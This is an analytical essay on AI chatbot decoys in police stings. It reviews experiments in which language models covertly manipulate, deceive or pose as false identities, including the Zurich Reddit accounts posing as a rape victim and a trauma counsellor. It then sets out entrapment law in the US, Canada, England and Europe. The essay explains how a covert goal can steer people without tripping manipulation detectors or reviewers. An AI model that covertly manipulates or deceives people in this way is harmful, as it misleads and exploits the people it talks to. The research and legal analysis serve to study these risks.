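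In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies from the first model contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the second, which had no instructions to manipulate. Yet people who talked to the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed their views or signed a petition, and both models had more effect than the cards. On investments, the tactics made people more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but no more likely to switch sides or to stake their bonus. On supplements, the tactics helped to switch people's preferences, but neither model significantly affected what they then did.

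Tactics therefore sometimes helped, but using more than three times as many often made no measurable difference. One reason is that a simple count combines tactics that work in opposite directions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those that disparaged other people or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings tended to produce more. The model may also have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting, which would help explain why those conversations produced less change. And a model steering people towards a particular answer can select ordinary arguments that favour it, which would persuade people without being flagged as manipulation.

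Shen and colleagues reached a similar result with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, such as making a lonely user depend on it. The researchers applied four existing automated methods for spotting manipulation, but none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which a covert incentive alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics.

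LURE's instruction to move the conversation towards a transaction was a covert goal of this type. It probably did little harm with sellers who had already advertised. In a sting aimed at people who had not advertised, the same instruction could push them towards an offence without producing any message that a reviewer would flag. A reviewer who counted guilt trips might approve a decoy with this instruction and reject a clumsier one whose pleading had mostly put people off. Reviewers would learn more by comparing how many people accept one plain offer from a decoy with how many accept when the decoy has a goal to pursue.

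### Advice to lie and milder moral judgements

Petitions and donations are lawful, and most people would call them good. Research on dishonesty began with much weaker models. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying. Some first read a short piece of advice written by a person or by GPT-2, an early language model. Those who read dishonest advice from GPT-2 reported an average die roll of 4.99, compared with 4.22 for those who received no advice.

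*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler version that the same team ran with 1,817 people and a somewhat larger model, GPT-J. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. A one was worth 50p and a six £3, although only a tenth of participants, chosen at random, received the money. Honest reports would average 3.5. People without advice reported 3.98 on average, so some of them were already lying. Those who read AI advice encouraging dishonesty reported 4.59 on average, and 32% of them claimed a six, compared with 21% of those without advice.

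AI advice to be honest had no detectable effect, with an average of 4.00. Advice written by people was no more or less effective than the model's, and telling readers that an AI had written the advice did not weaken its effect. A suspect who realises they are talking to software may therefore still be influenced by it.

The asymmetry between honest and dishonest advice fits the researchers' explanation that people who want to lie are looking for an excuse. Participants who knew the source of their advice rated an inflated report as more justifiable (41 against 28 out of 100) and more common after dishonest advice than after honest advice. A decoy offers the same kind of excuse when it remarks that half the bicycles on the site are stolen anyway, though the remark may look like small talk in a transcript.

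The private die roll also has a limitation in common with a sting. The researchers could see that a group reported too many sixes, but could not tell which participants had lied, or which liars would have lied without the advice. That uncertainty is acceptable in an experiment, which only needs the average, but it is a problem in a police report that names one person.

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, re-analysed the original data and confirmed the direction, size and statistical significance of the main findings, so an error in the calculations is unlikely. The re-analysis does not show how new participants would respond, especially to a current model that can answer objections. The 2023 advice consisted of fixed texts of at most 100 words, and the original researchers had discarded incoherent ones before participants read them.

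Later research suggests that people may cheat more when they can leave the dishonest part to someone else. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, over 84% of participants behaved dishonestly when they only had to set a goal for an AI that would act for them. The set-up made cheating easier without anyone persuading them, perhaps because they never had to spell out the lie. A decoy can structure an offer similarly, by promising that a friend will steal the bicycle and file off the serial number, so that the buyer only has to hand over cash.

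Chatbots may also affect how wrong an act seems. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants spoke with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change their judgement of four scenarios and discussed something neutral, such as cats and dogs, after the other four. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, the average was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned.

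There are good reasons to treat this result as preliminary. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Unusually high ratings tend to fall when people answer again, and unusually low ones tend to rise, so some movement in the intended direction was likely without any persuasion. The researchers report that further analyses rule this out, but the ratings before their neutral conversations averaged about 5.6, so less of this movement would be expected in them. A better design would have assigned the direction at random.

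The participants judged other people's behaviour and did nothing wrong themselves. Their views on punishment did not become significantly more lenient. The researchers infer that participants were unaware of the influence because they rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. At most, the experiment suggests that a decoy could soften a person's view of a minor wrong. A half-point change in how someone rates favouritism at work is very weak evidence of whether they would commit a robbery.

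### Eight weeks of hints and one direct conversation

Nearly all these experiments paid people to sit through a conversation on a topic the researchers had chosen. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant similar to popular commercial ones and recruited 3,160 Americans, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

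The covert campaign changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a broader measure of attitudes shifted slightly. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view, and this changed support by 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that the covert argument seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even people who received at least one covert argument moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, by the researchers' estimate. Users who gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments but did not change their minds any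 more than others. A passing remark on basic income in a chat about household budgets is probably a weak form of persuasion.

The important contrast is between a hint dropped into a conversation about something else and a sustained conversation about the matter itself. Hiding the aim cannot explain the difference in results, because the models in the petition experiments were also told to conceal their intent, and they raised signing by more than 12 points. Most stings need a sustained conversation. Kit hid its identity, but it openly asked Daniel to buy a stolen bicycle, and asked again when he said no. The eight-week result is more reassuring about a persona that sits in a protesters' group chat and occasionally expresses approval of sabotage.

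That reassurance is limited because basic income seldom comes up in ordinary life, while an undercover persona can choose a group that discusses its topic every day. Velez and colleagues also let their assistant raise the subject no more than once in a conversation. Even so, users became slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A decoy that pushes harder is more likely to lose its target, which protects some people, particularly those with no strong reason to stay.

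An experiment on Reddit in 2025 came closer to undercover work, because its subjects were unpaid and had not been told about it. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts for several months on r/changemyview, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments without disclosing that a model wrote them, and some posed as people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Forum users can award a mark to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned these marks several times as often as ordinary users' comments. After the moderators made the experiment public and complained, the researchers decided not to publish.

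The episode shows that a model can maintain false identities among people who have not agreed to take part in research, and can persuade some of them. It is weaker evidence of how persuasive such personas are, because they were compared with whatever other users happened to write. People also go to that forum to hear opposing views, so like those who had the open conversation about basic income, they were already giving the subject their attention.

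### From petitions to serious crime

None of these experiments measures how many people a chatbot could talk into a serious crime. Signing a petition takes a minute and few people regret it. The worst act anyone was invited to commit was an undetectable lie about a die roll, which paid at most £2.50 more than the truth. A person who considers selling drugs or meeting a child risks prison and the loss of a job, and most people would also have to act against their conscience. The 19.7-point effect in the petition experiment therefore does not show that a decoy could make one suspect in five commit a robbery. Researchers cannot ethically run the experiment that would give the real figure, and Akbulut and colleagues deliberately kept the stakes low for that reason.

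A decoy can lower some of these barriers. It can say that the parents are away, that the police never check that car park or that a friend has done this dozens of times. The target then decides as if the risk were small, which brings the situation closer to the private die roll. The real risk of prison is as high as it could be, but it deters only people who know about it.

Researchers had to pay participants for their attention, and several name this as the main reason their results might not hold in daily life. Undercover personas don't need to pay, because a person who believes he has found a girlfriend, a customer or a fellow activist will keep replying for free. The experiments also relied on conversations between strangers that lasted minutes, except for the eight-week study, whose assistant did not try to befriend participants. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance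 among the settings that still need testing. If a relationship with a chatbot makes its requests harder to refuse, as friendship often does between people, the short experiments understate what a decoy could achieve over a longer period.

For serious crimes, even a very small persuasive effect would make a decoy's reports unreliable. Suppose a decoy makes a plain offer to 10,000 people and ten accept. If a more persuasive version gets 20 acceptances from a comparable 10,000, it has raised the acceptance rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but at least half of the people it reports would have turned down the plain offer. Velez and colleagues could not distinguish a shift of one full percentage point from chance, even with more than 2,500 people in their final comparison.

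## When an offer becomes inducement

Courts have to judge a single conversation, whereas researchers can compare thousands in an experiment. Nobody can show a jury how the same defendant would have answered a plainer message, so courts look at what the decoy said and did.

In *United States of America v. Leslie C. Mayfield* (2014), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, defined inducement as soliciting a crime and also doing something else that creates a risk that a person who would not commit it if left alone will do so. The definition applies to government agents, and lawyers call the additional conduct a "plus factor". The court's examples are repeated attempts at persuasion, fraudulent representations, threats, coercion, harassment, rewards beyond what the crime usually brings, and pleas based on need, sympathy or friendship. Any other conduct that creates the same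 risk also counts.

Leslie Mayfield was working a temporary job after serving a long prison sentence for an armed carjacking. By his account, a co-worker named Jeffrey Potts, who was secretly a federal informant, invited him first to deal cocaine and then to rob a house where traffickers stored it. Mayfield refused both. Potts brought up the robbery every day at work, talked about Mayfield's family and showed off a truck that he said an earlier robbery had paid for. When Mayfield could not afford to repair his car, Potts gave him $180. Soon after, Potts pointed to Mayfield's old gang tattoo and mentioned that he himself still belonged to the gang. Mayfield took this as a threat about the debt and agreed to the robbery that day.

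The trial judge barred the entrapment defence, and Mayfield received a 322-month sentence. The full appeals court ordered a new trial. It held that a reasonable jury could find that Potts's tactics together amounted to inducement, but did not decide whether any one of them would have been enough.

### Offers, requests and lies

An opportunity makes an offence possible, while solicitation is a request to commit it. If Kit had simply written to Daniel offering a stolen bicycle at the usual price, that would have been solicitation but not inducement under *Mayfield*, even though Kit made contact and proposed the crime. Most federal appeals courts agree that solicitation alone is not inducement. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, counts almost any solicitation as inducement, but prosecutors there can defeat the defence by proving predisposition. If an AI decoy made plain offers to strangers,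 its operator could therefore face questions in New York about each person's past that would not come up in Chicago.

It is harder to say when deception counts as inducement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, pretence and deceit do not establish inducement, yet the Seventh Circuit's list includes "fraudulent representations". The two positions are consistent if lies about who the decoy is, which every sting needs, are allowed, but lies that make the offence seem more attractive, safer or more justified can count as inducement. Kit's false name is a disguise, whereas the invented friend in debt gives Daniel a reason to buy. Some disguises also provide a motive, as when a persona posing as a girlfriend gives a man a reason to please her before she has asked for anything.

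Whether a reward is excessive depends on the usual terms of the crime. In Daniel's case, offering a £1,500 bicycle for £80 might be too generous if thieves normally ask £150. Judge Bauer, dissenting in *Mayfield*, pointed out that the reward for this robbery was no greater than for others of its kind, and the majority largely accepted that. The majority relied instead on the campaign of persuasion that accompanied the ordinary offer.

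Judge Easterbrook, also dissenting, argued that no ordinarily law-abiding person would join a robbery that might mean killing three armed guards, whatever an informant said. The objection is serious because the persuasion experiments tested nothing nearly as dangerous. But it assumes that Mayfield thought he could safely refuse. If he believed that a gang would punish him over the debt, refusing would have seemed dangerous too.

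### The subjective and objective tests

Joseph Sherman was trying to give up drugs when he met Kalchinian, apparently another patient of the same doctor. Kalchinian was also a government informer who had not yet been sentenced for selling narcotics. He said his treatment was not working and asked Sherman to find him a supplier. Sherman avoided the subject at first, but after repeated requests he began buying narcotics and sharing them with Kalchinian, charging him little more than his share of the cost.

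In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Sherman had been entrapped, but they disagreed about why. The majority applied the subjective test. It found inducement in the repeated requests and appeals to sympathy, and too little evidence that Sherman had been ready to sell narcotics before Kalchinian approached him. The defence requires inducement under this test, but as the Seventh Circuit puts it in *Mayfield*, no level of inducement can help a defendant who was already predisposed.

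Justice Frankfurter, writing for the other four, wanted an objective test, under which police should act in a way likely to draw in only people ready to commit the crime, not those who would normally resist ordinary temptation. He argued that if police solicit two suspects in the same way, one should not go to jail simply because he has a previous conviction.

Suppose an AI decoy makes two men the same offer. Each man refuses three times, the decoy answers each refusal with a sadder story, and both men finally accept. One of them sold stolen bicycles last month. Under the subjective test, he will probably lose his defence, while the other man may win. The objective test would give both men the same result. It therefore suits software well, because a ruling on one set of instructions would be useful in every case where the decoy followed them.

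Under Frankfurter's test, some people who were already offending go free. Judge Learned Hand, who had heard an earlier appeal by Sherman, feared that prosecutors might never secure convictions for crimes carried on in secret if they could not answer a claim of inducement with evidence of predisposition. Hand's fear seems too pessimistic if police can still make plain offers, though the test would stop them from pressing people who refuse.

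Colquitt notes that only a minority of American jurisdictions use the objective test. Gibson's *Statutory Adoption of the Objective Test for Entrapment* (2022) urges Congress to adopt it because of tactics in federal terrorism stings. Gibson cites research by Jesse Norris and Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk, who looked for six indicators of entrapment in more than 500 terrorism cases and found at least three in half the cases. The most common were a defendant with no earlier terrorism offences, a plan the government had proposed, and heavy government control of the plot. None of these would be a plus factor by itself under *Mayfield*, so the figure does not mean that half the defendants could have shown inducement.

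### Canada's ten factors

Norman Mack had five drug convictions but testified that he had given up drugs. An acquaintance acting on police orders spent six months trying to get him to supply cocaine. Mack kept refusing until the acquaintance and his associates became threatening. The Supreme Court of Canada stopped the prosecution in *R. v. Mack* (1988).

Canadian police need some ground for suspicion before they offer someone an opportunity to commit an offence. Even then, they may not induce the offence. To decide whether they did, a judge considers what an average person who was not predisposed would have done, so Mack's record could not excuse the threats. A case summary titled *Regina v Mack* lists ten factors for this decision.

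Four of the factors a judge considers concern pressure: how many attempts the police made, what kind of deceit or reward they used, whether they made threats, and whether they exploited compassion, sympathy or friendship. Two concern the target: whether an average person in the same position would have given in, and whether police exploited a particular vulnerability such as an addiction. The other four concern the operation as a whole: the type of crime and whether police could have detected it by other means, whether they started the offence or joined one already in progress, whether their part was out of proportion to the defendant's, and whether their conduct undermined other constitutional values.

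The factors about the target matter most when a decoy adapts to each person. Two suspects could receive equally mild messages, but one message might mention a sick child because the software had learned of the child from an old post.

### Unexceptional opportunities and passive investigators

The leading English case is *R v Looseley* (2001), in which the House of Lords considered two police operations. In the first, an undercover officer who had heard that Looseley might supply drugs phoned him and asked for some, and Looseley readily agreed. In the second, officers sold a man cheap contraband cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin. He said he was not really into heroin but eventually obtained some. The Lords upheld Looseley's conviction and thought the trial judge in the second case had been entitled to stop the prosecution.

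According to the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers*, police generally act properly if they present someone with an "unexceptional opportunity" and do no more than others might have done in the circumstances. The comparison is with a genuine customer, who asks the price and may ask again if a wary dealer hesitates, but rarely supplies the dealer with cheap cigarettes for weeks beforehand.

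The European Court of Human Rights' language sounds stricter. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), two officers asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin, and he bought it from someone else. The court ruled his trial unfair because the officers had not investigated in an "essentially passive" manner and nothing suggested that he would have committed the offence without them. Taken literally, "essentially passive" would rule out almost any test purchase, since a buyer has to ask for something. Lord Hoffmann made this point in *Looseley*, and the case summary *Police Entrapment is no defence to Criminal Act* records the Lords' view that English law did not differ appreciably from human rights law.

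*Bannikova v Russia* (2010) made the European standard more specific. The court looks at why the authorities began the operation and whether they joined criminal activity or instigated it. Signs of pressure include making the first contact, renewing an offer after a refusal, prompting insistently, offering an above-average price and appealing to compassion. Bannikova lost, largely because the security service had recorded her discussing a forthcoming cannabis sale before it arranged its own purchase.

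If the case file does not show whether agents incited the offence, the European court examines how the national court handled the incitement claim, including whether the defence had access to the relevant evidence. A police force that kept an AI decoy's instructions secret could therefore have trouble defending its use, even if the decoy worked properly.

### Who must prove it, and what happens next

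Courts that agree on what counts as inducement can still give defendants very different chances of establishing it, because they assign the burden of proof differently. In the United States, the defendant has to offer only some evidence of inducement and of a lack of predisposition. The prosecution must then disprove one or the other beyond reasonable doubt. *Online Entrapment* (Gorman, 2023) contrasts this with Canada, where entrapment is considered only after a finding of guilt and the defendant must prove it.

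| Court | Who decides | Who has to prove it | Result if the claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Usually the jury | Prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt, once the defendant offers some evidence | Acquittal |
| Canada | The trial judge | Defendant, on the balance of probabilities | Stay of proceedings |
| England and Wales | The judge | Generally the defendant | Stay, or exclusion of evidence |
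| European Court of Human Rights | Judges reviewing the national trial | Prosecution, unless the claim is wholly improbable | National courts must exclude the evidence or achieve a similar result |

A stay ends the prosecution without declaring the defendant innocent. In *R. c. Pearson* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that entrapment concerns the state's faulty conduct, so the presumption of innocence does not apply. Canada can therefore put the burden of proving entrapment on the defendant once the prosecution has proved guilt. In the United States, by contrast, entrapment bears on guilt and belongs to the jury, because the majority in *Sherman* reasoned that Congress could not have meant its criminal laws to apply to innocent people whom the government had tempted into breaking them.

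Excluding evidence may have the same practical effect as a stay when the decoy's messages are the only evidence. If police also found stolen goods in the defendant's garage, excluding the messages could leave enough for a conviction. In *R v Syed* (2018, The National Archives), the defence at first sought both remedies but later stopped arguing that the choice between them could change the outcome. England did not always offer either remedy. *Sang Is Dead, Loosely Speaking* (Bronitt, 2002) describes an earlier House of Lords ruling, *R v Sang*, that recognised no entrapment defence and no discretion to exclude evidence merely because an agent provocateur had obtained it. Singapore had followed that approach.

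American defendants rarely win entrapment appeals, even though the burden of proof favours them. Colquitt found 138 appellate opinions from 2002 that dealt with an entrapment defence, and the defence succeeded in seven of them. These figures leave out acquittals at trial and dropped charges, so they do not give the defence's overall success rate. A successful appeal can also come late. Keith Jacobson had finished his sentence of community service when the Supreme Court reversed his conviction.

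### Two men who answered messages

In *United States v. Poehlman* (2000), the Ninth Circuit reviewed about six months of emails between Mark Poehlman and a government agent posing as "Sharon", a mother of three. Poehlman, a lonely divorced man, was looking online for a woman who would accept his cross-dressing and foot fetish. He answered Sharon's advertisement and said he wanted a long-term relationship leading to marriage. Sharon said she wanted a "special man teacher" for her children. Poehlman asked what she meant and offered to teach them proper morals.

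Sharon told Poehlman there could be nothing between them, asked what his first lesson would be, and hinted that she liked to watch. He eventually understood that she meant sex and agreed. He wrote out his plans in detail at her prompting, then travelled from Florida to California, where officers arrested him.

The appeals court reversed his conviction because Sharon had done more than give him an opportunity. She had made his willingness to abuse the children a condition of her continued interest in him. The agent used his lawful wish for a partner and a family to draw him towards a crime. A summary of the last few emails would have shown a man describing a serious offence in his own words, but would have left out the earlier emails, which showed that the idea had come from the agent.

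*State v. Solomon* (2018) was decided on persistence over a much shorter time. A detective in Washington State advertised on an adults-only section of a website as a young woman seeking casual sex. When Joshua Solomon replied, the detective claimed to be 14. Over four days the detective sent him nearly 100 messages, many sexually graphic, and kept soliciting him although he refused. Solomon turned the offer down seven times before he agreed to meet.

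The trial judge dismissed the charges, and the Washington Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal on the ground of outrageous government conduct, a doctrine separate from entrapment. It comes from the constitutional right to due process and allows a judge to end a case when the state's behaviour offends basic fairness, even if the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Judges in Washington consider, among other things, whether police instigated the crime, overcame the defendant's reluctance by persistent solicitation, or controlled the criminal activity. The state's Supreme Court had used the same doctrine in 1996 to dismiss the case against Amy Lively, even though a jury had rejected her entrapment defence.

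American courts rarely accept this argument, so *Solomon* is weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere. But the facts of the case would fit the Seventh Circuit's definition of inducement, which includes repeated attempts at persuasion.

A suspect's first refusal may count for little if he later resumes contact. In the First Circuit's *United States of America v. Nelson Medina-Ortiz* (2025), an FBI agent posing as a girl told a man that she was 14, and he replied that he did not go out with minors. A couple of hours later he wrote "Hi". He then sent a sexually suggestive picture before the agent began asking what else they might do together. The court found no inducement, and contrasted the case with an earlier one, *Gamache*, in which a detective posing as a mother had been the first to suggest sex with her children.

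The First Circuit's reasoning depends heavily on the order of events. The agent later asked several leading questions, including whether he would bring condoms, and those would look much worse if they had come before his picture. Courts sometimes side with the defendant in such cases. The Seventh Circuit (2022) ruled that a jury should have considered entrapment in the case of Robert Anderson, who had traded hundreds of messages with an FBI agent posing first as a woman of 18 and later as a girl of 15.

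### Four hard cases for an AI decoy

A persona called Elena might write affectionately to a man for four months and then ask him to carry a package of drugs. If she says "do it for me", she is appealing to friendship, and most courts would recognise that as inducement. The case is harder to judge if she only mentions that a friend pays £300 for deliveries. This request contains no plea, but he may still agree because he hopes to please her. *Poehlman* and the Canadian factors on exploiting emotions both suggest that a court should take the relationship into account.

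The English case *R v Moore and Burrows* (2013) points the other way. The defence argued that undercover officers had made a poor and vulnerable woman dependent on cheap goods, which she could resell, before one of them asked her where he could get cocaine. Her applications failed at trial. Unless there is good evidence that the man was already carrying drugs, Elena's affection should still count as a plus factor, because a stranger's offer would not have come with four months of companionship.

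A decoy that instantly answers every doubt presents a different problem, because the suspect may never refuse. A man might ask whether the police watch the car park, whether anyone will get hurt and whether the owner is insured, and get a soothing answer each time. Real criminals reassure their partners too, and in *Medina-Ortiz* the agent told the nervous man "its jus me!!" without inducing anything. But in *Poehlman* the Ninth Circuit gave weight to the way Sharon, as the children's mother, eased any fear that the activity was harmful or inappropriate. Telling the man where the car park is has little effect on his decision. But if the decoy invents reasons why the theft is safe and harmless, it removes the considerations that might have stopped him, so each such answer is an attempt at persuasion even if he never says no.

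Politely repeating an offer once is probably not inducement in most American courts. If Daniel says no and Kit writes a week later, "Still have that bike if you change your mind", Kit has added little pressure. Lord Hoffmann accepted in *Looseley* that officers may need some persistence with wary drug dealers. But under *Bannikova*, renewing an offer after a refusal is a sign of incitement, so even one repetition would weaken the state's case in Europe.

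Daniel's first response should make a difference. If he asked, "How do I know you're not police?", he was showing the kind of caution a dealer would, and a second message might reasonably answer him. If he said, "No, that's not for me", he had decided against the offer. Silence is ambiguous, but repeating the offer after getting no reply can still become pressure. LexPlug's *United States v. James Barta*, a summary of a bribery case, lists repeated unanswered emails and calls among the plus factors, along with false promises of a lucrative contract and an appeal to friendship.

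The last example is an offer set to match a known debt. Suppose a man has posted that he is £640 behind on his rent, and the decoy offers him £640 to deliver stolen phones. If that is the usual fee for such a delivery, the reward is not excessive. The message does not mention his rent either, so it contains no plea. But the amount makes the offer much more tempting to him than to most people.

In *Mayfield*, the judges noted that Potts approached his target at a moment of acute financial need, though he also created a debt and seemed to threaten punishment over it. English judges can also take vulnerability into account, according to *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process*, a guide from the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row. A court could reasonably find inducement if the operator's software had looked up the debt and chosen the sum to match. But the transcript would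 look the same if the match were a coincidence, so the defence would need to know what information the decoy had about the man.

### Whether skill itself can be inducement

In all four examples the decoy does something that a court could name. A very persuasive model might avoid every item on the lists and still get more people to agree than a clumsy one that pleads. This suggests an argument that persuasive skill can itself be inducement:

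1. Extra conduct counts as inducement because it creates a risk that people who would otherwise not commit the crime will do so.
2. A more persuasive decoy creates more of that risk than a less persuasive one making the same offer.
3. The risk matters equally whether it comes from pleading or from well-chosen words.
4. A decoy that creates as much risk as pleading does therefore induces the offence, even if it never pleads.

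The first premise is close to the Seventh Circuit's explanation in *Mayfield*. The second has experimental support for lawful acts, since some persuasion strategies produced more petition signatures than others. Nobody has shown that the same holds for serious crimes, though persuasive skill probably makes a difference there too.

The main objection is to the third premise. Under *Mayfield*, the risk has to come from something the agent does besides soliciting the crime, and being good at soliciting is not a further act. An undercover officer with a warm voice may get more people to agree than a colleague who mumbles, but it would be odd if only the first officer's arrests were entrapment. Officers also could not know in advance when they were being too persuasive. Real criminals can be persuasive too, so a target who gives in to a persuasive decoy might also have given in to one of them.

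An operator chooses how persuasive an AI decoy will be. The operator picks the model, writes its instructions and may test several versions before keeping the one that gets the most people to agree. Records can prove each of these acts. A police force can also pick its most charming officer, but it cannot compare different versions of that officer across thousands of people. Under *Looseley*, a court can compare the decoy with ordinary criminals. If the decoy persuades reluctant people far more often than they do, the opportunity it offers is no longer unexceptional.

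This reply supports only part of the argument, because a version may get more agreement simply by sounding more like a real dealer. People who were already willing then stop suspecting a trap, without being pressured. The better conclusion is that choosing or training a decoy for its ability to overcome reluctance should count as a plus factor, but making it more believable should not. None of these judgments goes that far, and a defendant who made the argument today would probably also have to point to particular messages.

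Skill would still matter to a court that rejected the argument. The Seventh Circuit reasons that the greater the inducement, the less a defendant's agreement shows about whether he was predisposed. Jurors can allow for this when an informant has pestered someone for weeks, but they are less likely to when they read a short, friendly chat without knowing that the operator chose its wording because it had worked on people who first said no.

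## Whether the person was predisposed before the first message

Under the subjective test, a defendant who was induced still loses the entrapment defence if prosecutors prove predisposition, meaning that the defendant was ready to offend before the decoy made contact. Contact with an AI decoy usually begins with the first message, and almost everything the decoy records comes after that.

Wanting what a crime would bring does not make a person ready to commit it. Many people would like a £1,500 bicycle for £80 but would refuse a stolen one. Curiosity is even weaker evidence, since someone may ask how a fraud works without any thought of committing one. A criminal record shows that a person was once ready to commit some crime, though perhaps a very different one. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Mayfield* (2014), the informant picked Mayfield because he had a record, but the judges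 still wanted a jury to decide whether he was predisposed. Mayfield could point to the programmes against reoffending he had joined after prison. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that people with no criminal past can also be predisposed.

Quick agreement is good evidence of predisposition in some cases, but it is not the same thing. The judges who first heard Mayfield's appeal reasoned that he must have been predisposed because only someone who already was would join such a dangerous robbery. By that logic, nobody who agreed to a dangerous crime could have been entrapped.

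### Sorrells and Russell

Predisposition entered the U.S. Supreme Court's case law with the case of Sorrells, who fetched whiskey for a fellow veteran. The Court limited the entrapment defence to "otherwise innocent" people, so a defendant who raised it would have to accept a searching inquiry into his own conduct and predisposition.

The evidence about Sorrells was mixed. A factory timekeeper testified that Sorrells had not missed a pay day since 1924, and neighbours vouched for his character. Three prosecution witnesses said he had a reputation as a rum runner, but nobody testified that he had ever possessed or sold liquor before. He returned with half a gallon in under half an hour, so he at least knew where to get liquor. The Court decided a jury should have considered his defence.

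The evidence of predisposition was much stronger in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Russell* (1973). An undercover agent offered Richard Russell and two associates a scarce methamphetamine ingredient in return for half of what they made. One associate said he had been making the drug for months, and the other gave the agent a sample from an earlier batch. The agent also saw an empty bottle of the ingredient on his first visit, and a later search found bottles he had not supplied. Russell conceded that he might have been predisposed, and the majority held that this defeated his defence.

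Justice Stewart objected that the subjective test lets prosecutors use rumours, the defendant's bad reputation and the agents' own reasons for choosing the defendant as evidence. He also thought it misleading to say that a person who had committed a crime was not predisposed to it, because committing it proved the person capable of it. The majority acknowledged doubts about whether anyone could prove predisposition with enough certainty, but kept it as the principal element of the defence.

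### Twenty-six months of letters to Keith Jacobson

In February 1984, Jacobson, a 56-year-old farmer in Nebraska, ordered two magazines from a California bookshop. They contained photographs of nude boys, which were legal to receive at the time. He later testified that he had expected pictures of men aged 18 or older. Congress then outlawed receiving sexually explicit images of children by post, and postal inspectors found his name on the shop's mailing list. The U.S. Supreme Court described what happened next in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). The Postal Service invented every sender in the table except Produit Outaouais, which belonged to the Customs Service.

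| Sender | What the government sent | What Jacobson did |
|---|---|---|
| American Hedonist Society, January 1985 | A membership form and a questionnaire on sexual tastes | Joined; gave pre-teen sex the second-highest of four ratings, but said he opposed paedophilia |
| Midlands Data Research, May 1986 | A letter about interest in youth that left the ages unclear | Asked for more information and wrote that he was interested in "teenage sexuality" |
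| Heartland Institute for a New Tomorrow | A survey, a claim to be lobbying for sexual freedom, and a list of pen pals | Reported an above-average but not high interest in pre-teen material; complained about threats to press freedom; wrote to none of the pen pals |
| "Carl Long" | Friendly letters that echoed his interests | Wrote that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties; stopped after two letters |
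| Produit Outaouais, spring 1987 | A brochure for illegal photographs | Placed an order, which never arrived |
| Far Eastern Trading Company, spring 1987 | A letter attacking censorship, followed by a catalogue | Ordered an illegal magazine; officers arrested him after delivering a copy |

Police searched Jacobson's house and found the two bookshop magazines and the government's mailings, but nothing else to suggest an interest in child pornography. He explained that the letters about "hysteria" had made him curious to see what the material was.

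The government did not dispute that it had induced Jacobson, so the Court had to decide whether he was predisposed. Five of the nine justices held that prosecutors must prove the defendant was ready to commit the crime before agents first approached him, and that this readiness was independent of the government's attention. Jacobson was ready by the time he ordered the material, but by then the government had spent more than two years telling him that he had, or should have, a right to it.

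The majority gave the 1984 purchase little weight because it was legal and showed at most a general inclination that a person could act on lawfully or unlawfully. Most people obey laws they disagree with, so doing something while it is legal is weak evidence that a person is ready to do it once it is a crime. The majority likewise read his replies to the letters as evidence of his tastes and his willingness to support a cause.

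Justice O'Connor, writing for the dissenters, pointed out that Jacobson had received only two opportunities to buy illegal material and had taken both. He could have thrown the letters away, and no agent had threatened him or appealed to his friendship. She argued that the court should assess his predisposition at the moment the government first suggested a crime, not when it first wrote to him. Otherwise, a drug buyer could claim that the seller's description of the drug had created the urge to try it.

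O'Connor was right that the letters put less pressure on Jacobson than an informant's daily pestering would have. But she would measure predisposition just before the government suggests the crime, so a decoy could spend months changing someone's attitude and the result would count as the person's own predisposition. Elena, the affectionate persona who eventually asks a man to carry drugs, could change his attitude before she mentions a package. The majority's rule covers that period because it requires predisposition before the government's first contact. The majority also answered O'Connor's concern about ordinary stings by saying that Jacobson would probably have had no defence to put to a jury if he had promptly accepted a simple offer.

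His first questionnaire is the reply least affected by the campaign, because he had received only one letter when he filled it in. It is fairly good evidence that he had the inclination before the campaign began, but much weaker evidence that he would have broken the law to satisfy it.

The inspector who wrote as Carl Long used "mirroring", or reflecting the interests of the person he was writing to. A chatbot can do this in every message. If it repeats a suspect's complaint in slightly stronger words and the suspect agrees, the transcript will show the suspect endorsing a statement that the chatbot made first.

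### Willing but unable

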